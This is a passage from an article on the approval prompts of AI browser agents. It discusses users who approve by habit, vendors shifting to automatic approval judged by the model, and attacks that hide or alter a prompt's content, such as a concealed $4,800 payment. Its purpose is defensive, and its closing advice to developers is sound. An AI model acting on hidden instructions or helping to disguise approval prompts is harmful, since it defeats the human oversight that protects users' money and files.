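The other objection is that most bad approvals will come from people who see the prompt clearly and press "Allow" out of habit. Delimarsky admits that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning. An agent that asks before every action makes this more likely, because nearly all its requests are harmless.

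Vendors have responded by showing fewer approval prompts. In the Cowork version of Claude's side panel, the default mode is now "Automatically approve", in which Claude checks each action for safety and asks only when needed. Anthropic recommends supervising work that involves money or important files, and suggests switching back to manual approval for it. In OpenAI's cloud browser, users can have ChatGPT review the address of each new website and ask only if it seems unsafe.

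Showing fewer prompts should make each one more noticeable, but the user then relies on an AI model to decide which actions need approval. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. It also tells them that monitoring tasks is their most important protection, which is a lot to expect of people who delegated the task to avoid watching it.

Habitual approval is probably a larger problem than UI redressing. A person who approves everything will approve a $4,800 payment whether or not an attacker hides the amount, so defences against redressing protect only people who read the prompt. Those people still need them, because careful reading does not help when the text is hidden. Developers can reduce both risks by asking for approval rarely, drawing the prompt where the website cannot cover or alter it, and stating the amount and recipient in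 full.
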